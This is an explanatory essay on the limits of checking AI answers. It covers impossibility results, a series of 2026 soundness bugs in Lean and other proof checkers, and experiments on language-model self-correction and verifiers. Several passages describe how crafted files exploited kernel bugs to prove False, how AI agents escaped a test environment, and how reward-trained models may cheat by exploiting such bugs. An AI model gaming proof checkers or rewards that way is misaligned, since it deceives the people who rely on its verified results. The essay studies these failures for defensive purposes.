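The theorem covers linear programming, basis pursuit and LASSO. Linear programming finds the best value of a simple formula under simple constraints, and the other two are related methods from statistics and signal processing. The theorem holds for infinitely many specific sets of inputs to these problems, but not for arithmetic in general.

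The questions that expose an AI's mistakes may also be very long. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for an AI written in MATLAB, one such question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program. They expect that the question only has to include the small part of the program that handles arithmetic. A large language model has no obvious part of that kind, so the question might have to contain the whole model, which is far more text than such models accept. Shorter questions that the AI gets wrong may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

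The definition of an error matters as well. As Bastounis and colleagues define it, an answer is wrong if it is more than 0.1 away from every optimal choice of treatment times. Suppose treatment 1 delivers ½ unit per second and treatment 2 delivers a trillionth of a unit per second more. If an AI chooses treatment 1, Jen's treatment takes about four trillionths of a second longer, yet the answer counts as wrong. If we asked only for a plan that delivers almost exactly the right dose and takes at most a tenth of a second longer than necessary, a program could always answer correctly for rates near ½ by calculating the rates closely enough.

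### Why checking can be harder than solving

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for their problems, checking an answer can be harder than finding one, although we usually expect the opposite. Suppose that the AI tells Jen to use only treatment 1, and a perfectly reliable adviser has told us that using only treatment 2 is correct. We can solve the problem by repeating the adviser's answer, but we still don't know whether the AI was wrong. If the rates are equal, both answers are correct, and if treatment 2 is slightly faster, only the adviser's is. No checker that always finishes can tell these cases apart for every possible wording.

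This happens only because one of the problems has several correct answers. If every problem had exactly one, we could tell whether the AI's answer was right by comparing it with the adviser's.

Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a checker flips coins as it works and has a better than even chance of being right about each question. Another program could then try the checker on possible sequences of coin flips until sequences with a total probability above ½ had produced the same verdict. That verdict must be right, so this program would be a perfect checker that uses no coins, which the theorem rules out.

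Bastounis and colleagues show that for any checker, there is some question on which it has no better than an even chance of being right. A checker could still be right on 99% of the questions people actually ask, and someone who knew this could reasonably be almost sure of its verdicts. Their conclusion that an AI with human-level intelligence cannot be "almost sure" that it is right is therefore too strong if we take the phrase in its everyday sense.

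They also prove that an AI can sometimes give a correct answer that nobody can justify. This can happen if the programs for a₁ and a₂ in the earlier construction are changed so that, instead of running the AI, they search for a proof in ZFC that some particular answer is correct. If they find one, they change the rates to make that answer wrong. ZFC could then also prove by calculation that the answer is wrong, so it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the search never succeeds and the rates remain equal. Every way of dividing the 2 seconds is then correct, but ZFC cannot prove that any particular one is.

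### What saying "I don't know" gains

An AI that is allowed to abstain can reason consistently about Jen's treatment without ever being wrong. Given a question and a time limit, it compares the two rates to more and more decimal places. If it finds a difference before time runs out, it gives the answer and explains it. Otherwise it says "I don't know". Whenever the rates differ, it will answer correctly given enough time. When they are equal, it always abstains, even though any way of dividing the 2 seconds would have been right.

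The AI needs a time limit because it cannot tell in advance which questions it would eventually be able to answer. If it could, it could decide whether any two computable numbers are equal, which no program can do. Its "I don't know" therefore means only that it found no answer in the time allowed. Bastounis and colleagues use the term "'I don't know' function" for the division between the questions an AI will eventually answer and those on which it will always abstain. They say that chatbots will not be trustworthy until they compute such a function, at least implicitly.

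*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) does not apply the theorem directly to current language models, because it doesn't claim that they reason consistently in the theorem's strict sense. It also distinguishes the function in the theorem from the methods developers use, such as having a model decline to answer when its estimated confidence is low. A confidence threshold can reduce wrong answers, but it cannot guarantee that there are none.

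Ravikumar also argues that common benchmarks discourage abstention. On a test with four options per question, a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. He proposes that benchmarks treat correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate outcomes. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, for example, a random guess would lose half a point on average, and a model would do better to abstain unless it was more than 50% confident.

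### Three questions about impossibility results

We can ask three questions about any claim that checking an AI system is impossible.

- Does the paper define the property exactly, and is it the property we care about?
- Does the result concern every case or typical ones?
- May the system abstain?

Kang and Kim's 2026 paper includes a theorem about whether the software meant to contain AI agents can be shown to be safe. In the theorem, a program is unsafe if some input makes it break a given rule, such as "nothing leaves the test environment". Kang and Kim prove that no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. To see why, suppose Q is a program known to be unsafe. For any program p, we can write a new program that first runs p and then, if p halts, behaves like Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when p halts, so a program that could sort all programs could also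 solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The definition is exact as long as a computer can check whether a run of a given length has broken the rule. The proof also assumes that running p does not itself break the rule. But the formal rule may not cover everything we care about. Kang and Kim observe that if OpenAI had proved its test environment safe using a description in which the package service could only fetch packages, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

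The theorem concerns programs in general, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that such a proof exists before anyone uses them. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, because one could in principle check every state the machine can reach. In practice there are far too many states to check. Even a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle for real machines is therefore the amount of work, which the theorem doesn't measure.

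Allowing the checker to abstain makes the greatest difference, because the theorem is about a program that has to give a verdict on everything. A checker could instead approve a program only if it has a proof of safety, reject it only if it has found an exploit, and otherwise answer "don't know". If its proof system is sound and its own code has no bugs, this checker is never wrong about the formal rule. An organisation could run only the programs that the checker approves, but it would then have to do without some safe programs.

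## Bugs in the programs that check proofs

A checker that answers "don't know" whenever it lacks a proof can still be wrong if its own code has a bug. In 2026, people working with AI models found a series of bugs in programs that check formal proofs. Many of these bugs allowed a proof of False, the name proof assistants give to ⊥, and therefore a proof of any other statement. The bugs in Lean were programming errors, not contradictions in Lean's logic.

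### How a kernel limits what we have to trust

A proof assistant is a large program. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, lists its parts, including a parser, a compiler and a system for automating proofs. People rarely write out a formal derivation by hand. They write a short script, and programs called tactics fill in the missing steps. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks what they produce. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result and the user has to try something else.

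In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns the proof of A. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. False is a type with no members, so no expression should have this type.

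HOL Light and Isabelle use a method that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s in a program called LCF. They treat theorems as a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create. One such function takes the theorems A → B and A and returns the theorem B. The rest of the program can call these functions in any order.

Someone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to trust several things:

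- the logic, whose axioms and rules might be inconsistent
- the kernel's code, which might not follow those rules
- the compiler, the runtime system (which manages memory while a program runs), and any libraries the kernel uses, as well as the computer itself
- the evaluation software, which runs the kernel on someone else's file and confirms that the proof is complete, adds no axioms and ends with the right statement

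Lean can use an arithmetic library called GMP to calculate with large whole numbers. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, so Lean can no longer be built with them.

### A bad logic and a bad program

If a logic is inconsistent, a proof of False in it is a correct derivation, and every correct checker for that logic will accept it. Girard's contradiction in Martin-Löf's first type theory was an example, and removing it required changing the theory. If the logic is consistent but a bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of False, the proof contains an invalid step. A programmer can correct the kernel without changing the logic, and another checker for the same logic may well reject the proof.

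Confidence in Lean's logic rests on a relative consistency proof that Mario Carneiro gave in 2019 and notes in *Lean4Lean* (2024). It shows that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add axioms for certain very large sets. The proof would not help if the kernel departed from the rules he analysed.

The rules a checker should follow are also not always clear. Thomas, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, would like Lean to have a written mathematical specification instead of one defined implicitly by whatever the kernel accepts. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, includes about 30 test files that a checker may either accept or reject. Nobody knows of a way to derive False from these cases, but without an agreed rule, we can't say whether a checker has made a mistake.

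### Rocq and Lean before July 2026

The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of the critical bugs in its kernel. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), put the average at one a year. *Lean4Lean* attributes these bugs to the many features of Rocq's kernel and the ways they interact. Lean's designers chose simpler foundations, partly to avoid such bugs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history, though the number of reports depends on how hard people look.

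In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. In about 72 hours, the model found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and three in two other programs that check Lean proofs. Experts gave it hints, so it is hard to tell how much it could have found alone. The result seemed to confirm Lean's good reputation, but it came from a single search with one model, and by the end of July other people had found two ways to make Lean's official kernel accept a proof of False.

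### July: one false proof and two bugs

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check certain definitions for variables that nothing in the definition introduces. To exploit this, someone would have to run their own code in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), such code already had cruder ways of making Lean accept bad proofs. That version fixed the bug on 22 July.

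Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's file, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

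According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False on 28 July and reported it. Lean's developers published a correction an hour later.

The bug involved inductive types, which we build up in stages from basic operations called constructors. The natural numbers, for example, have the constructors 0 and "the next number". An inductive type is nested if it uses itself inside another type, like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles nested types by generating an auxiliary type. If the type in the list's position had a parameter that its constructors never mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked the value given for it.

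The part of Lean that translates source code does check these parameters, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. Kumar's file avoided that check by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did examine the expression that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, such as the first member of a pair, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type, so it wrongly accepted the ignored expression in Kumar's file. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it was fixed in the current version of nanoda, but the file passed a week-old version.

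Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the two bugs were found close together because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people must keep both programs up to date. A second checker protects much less well against a deliberate attack than against an accident. If two checkers each miss one accidental error in a thousand, independently, both will miss only one in a million. But an attacker needs only to find one bug in each checker and combine them in a single file, so the second checker roughly doubles the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

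Kumar's file did not fool people for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed it could find the trick, and so could Claude. The file was partly publicity for Kumar's new company, which uses a different proof checker. A disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts attention that a false lemma in the middle of a long proof would not.

### September: three more routes to False

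Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models.

One bug came from the way the kernel avoided repeating work. The kernel often has to decide by calculation whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It may therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel put expressions it had found equal into one group, and treated any two members of the group as equal. Whether it accepted a and c as equal then depended on which pairs it had checked before. A specially constructed file could use this to create a definition whose type and rule for calculation disagreed. The kernel now stores the result of each comparison separately.

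Another bug involved the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could prove "there is an even number" once with 2 and once with 4, extract the number from each proof, and conclude that 2 = 4. The kernel has a check to prevent this, which starts by determining whether an expression is a statement. When the kernel couldn't determine this, it assumed the expression wasn't a statement and skipped the rest of the check, instead of rejecting the expression.

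The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime system. For each object in memory, the runtime counts how many other parts of the program are using it, so that it can release the memory when none are left. A file could make this count exceed the largest number that fits in 32 bits and wrap around to the other end of its range. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the kernel could then end up using memory that the runtime had already released. This could happen even if the kernel's rules were correct. The runtime now stops changing the count once it gets too high.

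Only a deliberately constructed file can trigger any of the three bugs. According to the release notes, the bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who use Lean only on their own source code.

Lean's developers also added checks against bugs nobody had found. For example, the kernel generates rules for defining functions on each inductive type, and it now checks these rules instead of assuming they are correct. Such a check can stop a whole class of errors, including some no one has thought of.

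### Loopholes around the kernel

A file can also mislead people without affecting the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and these can change the meaning of what follows. A file could redefine the command that introduces a theorem, so that the text on the screen no longer matches the statement Lean records. It could also alter the installed copy of Lean. Mathematicians use the same feature to create convenient notation.

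The security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* in September 2026. The theorem is true, but Andrew Wiles's proof is long and difficult. Lean 4.33.1 showed blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical “proof” of the theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits found it with GPT-5.6 while experimenting with a new way of reviewing code.

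The notes for Lean 4.34.0 list two corrections to this function. It could use memory that the runtime had already released, and its compiled version could behave differently from the definition that Lean uses in proofs. The second fault matters for software verification because, when the two differ, a theorem about the definition may be false of the program that runs.

In a May 2025 message on Lean's Zulip forum, Jason Rute called for a checking tool that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for prizes. He wanted Lean's developers to treat a failure of this tool as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the fault was outside the kernel.

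Lean's developers now recommend a program called comparator for this purpose. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file.
2. Comparator runs the untrusted solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop it from affecting the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as a file that contains no runnable code.
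4. It compares the exported statement with the trusted one and has the proof checked outside the sandbox.

Comparator blocks tricks that depend on running code alongside the kernel, including those that use the bug Hulin found. It does not help if the exported proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The Collatz bug worked even with comparator, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026). Users can reduce this risk by also running a checker such as nanoda on the exported file.

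AI developers have reason to care about these loopholes. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any solution that is correct and passes comparator's tests. If someone trains a model by rewarding it for accepted proofs, a single way to prove False earns more reward than any mathematical skill, because it can be used to solve every problem on the list.

### Many checkers

The arena had only five checkers in February 2026, according to an update that Breitner posted in the Zulip Chat Archive. By late November it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The languages they use include COBOL, Java, and the typesetting language TeX. The arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. A checker can also decline a test or fail to finish it. These are the results for five of the entries:

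| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel 4.35.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| Lean4Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| tenet-jvm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21.0 min |

Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library. The times are calculated from the number of instructions each program executes, so they don't depend on the speed of a particular computer.

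Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accepted none, but some of them declined many tests, and a clean score is little evidence about bugs that the test suite does not yet cover. The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97 invalid proofs, but both accepted Kumar's file in July.

Separate programs can also make the same mistake. Nanoda would have caught both attacks that an OpenAI agent built on the grouped equalities, and it was safe from the memory bug because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But it accepted the proof that extracted data where it shouldn't have. Lean4Lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, is believed not to have that bug, but it had the one behind the Collatz file. Its code for inductive types is translated from the official kernel's, so the arena's page on Lean4Lean warns that it is "not really an independent implementation".

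### A smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who originally wrote Isabelle, responded to the Collatz "disproof" in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he acknowledged that someone might find a very serious new one tomorrow.

The argument for a smaller kernel is that a program that does less has fewer places for bugs. Isabelle's kernel has no special rules for inductive types. When a user defines a tree whose branches form a list of trees, another part of Isabelle constructs this type from simpler ones and proves the properties that the user expects. If that part makes a mistake, the kernel should reject its proofs. With this design, the error in Lean's handling of nested types would have inconvenienced users without letting them prove False.

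The drawback of this is that Isabelle has to justify calculations with an inductive type by applying theorems, whereas Lean's kernel can do them directly. A small kernel can also have a flaw in its rules for definitions. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu, 2015) describes how earlier versions of Isabelle allowed a user to define a type and a constant in terms of each other, which led to a contradiction.

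Breitner's project lean-inductive-models applies part of the same idea to Lean by translating inductive types into simpler forms and then checking the translation. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's attacks on the grouped equalities. In the arena, the entry called ind-models, which appears to be the same project, takes 36.0 minutes to check Mathlib, only 7% longer than the official kernel, so the extra check seems well worth running on proofs from an untrusted source.

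### Can a proof assistant verify its own kernel?

A proof that a kernel has no bugs must show that the code follows the rules of the logic and that those rules never lead to False. Gödel's second theorem allows a consistent system to prove the first part about its own kernel, but not the second.

John Harrison met this limit when he used HOL Light to verify its own kernel, which consisted of about 400 lines of code. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), he describes a detailed model of the kernel, written in HOL Light's own logic, and a proof that its rules preserve truth. He couldn't prove this for the exact logic he was using, so he proved two nearby results:

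- HOL Light proves that the kernel is sound for a weaker logic, without the axiom that an infinite set exists.
- HOL Light with an additional axiom, which provides a much larger set, proves that the kernel is sound for the full logic.

We need the additional axiom to define truth for the full logic. In that logic, we can start with an infinite set, form the set of all its subsets, then the set of all subsets of that, and so on. The definition of truth requires a collection that contains all these sets at once. HOL Light can construct each set, but not the whole collection. Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough to interpret the logic, and HOL Light can describe all of those.

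Gödel's theorem did little to reduce the value of this work as a search for bugs. The two results cover the same rules of inference, and the mistakes a programmer is most likely to make, such as confusing two variables with the same name, would probably have made either proof fail. The more practical limitations are that Harrison verified a model of the code rather than the code itself, and left out the rules for definitions.

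The work is also circular, since HOL Light's kernel checked the proofs about HOL Light's kernel. A bug in the kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof. If the proof's author was a human trying to find errors, this would happen only by accident. The check would be less reassuring if the author were an AI system that had learned to exploit the kernel.

Candle, a copy of HOL Light that Kumar's company uses as its checker, goes further. *Candle: A Verified Implementation of HOL Light* (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell, presents a proof that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof includes the machine code that the computer runs, so it covers the kind of memory error that affected Lean in September, but not faults in the processor. They carried out the proof in HOL4, whose logic is essentially the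 same as HOL Light's, so they had to assume, as Harrison did, that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. Candle can't check Lean proofs directly, because Lean uses a different logic.

MetaRocq is a project to verify a checker for Rocq in Rocq. The version that Sozeau and colleagues published in 2025 accepts a definition exactly when their written rules allow it. They could not prove everything they needed about the rules, and in particular they assumed that every calculation in the theory ends. This assumption implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, so Rocq can't prove the assumption if it is true. Their checker also leaves out several features of the real kernel, including the module system for organising large developments.

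Lean4Lean is both a working checker and an unfinished attempt to verify one. Carneiro and his collaborators have not yet formalised nested inductive types, which are among the last parts left. The Collatz bug was in this part, and completing the proof would have required someone to notice the missing check.

After verification, people no longer have to review the kernel's code, but they do have to review the specification and its assumptions, which are shorter and change less often. If the specification contained a mistake, the verification would be a correct proof of the wrong statement.

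### Will the bugs run out?

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Thomas and his co-author, Max, bet $256 on whether experts will mistake an AI-written false proof for a valid one. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent some of that time examining it. The loser will pay the money to a charity the winner chooses.

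Both expect people to find more soundness bugs and AI models to exploit them, but they disagree about whether people will notice. Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, argues that AI companies will train models on Lean because it gives a clear reward for each accepted proof. He says this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat, and adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by searching for them or found some because a model cheated during training.

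Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, thinks such tricks are fragile because a false proof has to look normal under every test that anyone thinks to apply. When he wrote out the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reported an error, and a program could repeat that test for every definition in a file. The exported proof cannot run code, so experts can examine it safely. He also points out that Lean is finite, which limits the number of places where a trick could be hidden.

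The length of AI-written proofs makes them harder to scrutinize. In August 2026 Claude began a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Anthropic reports that the final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems. People can't read all of these closely, so they have to rely on automatic tests. Thomas considers a small trick much more dangerous in a very large file than in a short one.

Any given version of Lean has only finitely many bugs, but Lean keeps changing. Version 4.34.0 alone included 159 changes, although most didn't affect the kernel. The reports from 2026 also don't show that the number of bugs is falling. If different people kept finding the same bugs, we could infer that few were left, but Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all found different ones. We should probably expect more, at least until searches by strong models stop finding any.

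Max can also win the bet without any bug in Lean, because a proof counts if its statement is subtly wrong. Thomas admits that he paid less attention to this possibility. It may be the easier way to deceive people, since no independent or verified kernel can detect it. A kernel bug, unlike a misstated theorem, has a remedy, because anyone can run the corrected kernel on all the old proofs, and those that relied on the bug will fail.

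## How well language models find errors in their own reasoning

No proof-checking kernel can check a language model's written reasoning, because the reasoning consists of ordinary sentences and formulas, and no fixed rules determine which steps are allowed, so even an invalid step goes unnoticed unless a reader recognises it. How often models recognise such errors has to be measured by experiment, and it depends on the model, the task and the method of checking.

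To measure how well a model finds its own errors, researchers need problems with known answers, and they have to count both the wrong answers it catches and the right answers it rejects. Suppose a model catches 90% of its wrong answers but also rejects 10% of its right ones. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, it rejects 45 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

People use the term "self-correction" for several methods that give very different results:

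- A model rereads its own answer without any new information.
- Other copies of the same model review the answer or produce their own.
- A verifier, which is a model trained to find errors, reviews the answer.
- A program outside the model checks the answer, for example by running a calculation or comparing it with a known solution.

### Asking a model to look again

In 2023 many researchers believed that a model could improve its reasoning just by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, asked it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again with the model's criticism attached. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

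| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered 200 of the school problems and got 191 right at first, but only 178 after two reviews. With so few mistakes to correct, a review can easily do more harm than good. If GPT-4 had corrected all nine mistakes but changed ten right answers to wrong ones, its score would still have fallen.

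Huang and colleagues found that some earlier researchers who reported large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. A student taking a multiple-choice test would also do better if told to try again after each wrong answer.

In another case, the request for a review contained clearer instructions than the original request. The earlier researchers had reported that review raised the score from 44% to 67% on a writing task with fixed requirements. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing its work and 75.1% after.

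These figures describe models from 2023, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) challenged the conclusion. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models often go back and change a step. But *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek was training to write mathematical proofs. When the model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

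### When copies make the same mistake

Using several copies of a model works better than asking one copy to reconsider, at least on problems with short answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer each school problem and then criticise each other's answers in two rounds of debate. This took nine responses per problem and raised the score from 76.7% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, with no debate, raised it to 88.2%.

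A vote removes mistakes that only a few copies make. It cannot remove a mistake that most of them make. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, with these results:

- On 80 questions, both answers are right.
- On 15 questions, it gives the same wrong answer twice.
- On 5 questions, it gives two different wrong answers.

Comparing the two runs exposes only 5 of the 20 mistakes. The runs agree on 95 questions, and 15 of those answers, about 16%, are wrong. If the model makes the same 15 mistakes every time, a hundred more runs won't expose them. Someone who didn't know the right answers couldn't tell this model from one that got all 95 right.

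### Training a verifier, and a verifier for the verifier

If a problem has a short final answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, but even these simple programs make mistakes. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of several. One lost the exponent when it read the answer a², and two others wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at higher rates. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was valid, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare.

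Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to read proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The verifier had to list the flaws in each proof and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

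Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0 to a proof deserving 0 earns full marks, even if the flaws it lists do not exist. The researchers closed this loophole with a "meta-verifier", a model that judges whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than ratings by mathematicians would be.

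The generator, the model that writes the proofs, also had to assess its own work. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the generator's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the generator accurately described its flaws, and nothing if it called the proof correct. A correct proof that the generator recognised as correct earned 1. The best strategy was to find and repair as many flaws as possible before submitting the proof.

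As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Labelling them by hand was slow, so the researchers automated it. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave a proof its lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, they used only automatic labels, and they report that these agreed well with expert judgement.

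For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 candidate proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It used the reviews to write better proofs, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
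| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 in that Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it solved had passed all 64 reviews, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own work. The same model wrote and reviewed all the proofs, so a model can learn to judge its own proofs much better than the untrained generator did. But the results cover only 24 competition problems, and open research problems might produce errors of a different kind.

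A proof that passes all 64 reviews could still be wrong, because the reviews come from the same model and may all miss a flaw that it has never learned to recognise. If the reviews were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all 64 missed it would be about 1 in 18 billion billion. If a flawed proof did pass, the automatic labelling would record it as correct, and later rounds of training would teach the verifier to accept more proofs like it.

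### OpenAI's unformalised proofs

The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are a harder test, because many contain claimed solutions to previously unsolved problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and the model wrote all 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that some have no Lean proof, and that OpenAI acknowledged these might contain errors.

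OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the website Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

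The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. That percentage isn't an error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day and some of the corrections concerned citations. It is unclear who found the errors. Fakti reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says researchers identified errors in some of the papers after the release. Both accounts could be true of different manuscripts.

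Review is slow partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague of the writer who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". This doesn't show that the result is wrong, and we can't judge how much the verdict is worth without knowing how often the same model rejects correct proofs of similar difficulty.

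The release could eventually help answer that question, because OpenAI says it will keep the earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. Researchers could give a model each original version without mentioning the correction and see whether it finds the error. They could also include manuscripts with complete Lean proofs to count false alarms, though someone would first have to confirm that each Lean statement matches the manuscript.

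### Catching an error without knowing the answer

Two answers from a model can show that it has made a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that forecasts football results. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

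For example, a model might estimate a 60% chance that a new bridge will open this year and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 120%. The Brier score of each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table adds the scores of the two forecasts.

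| Forecast that it opens | Forecast that it does not | Total if it opens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

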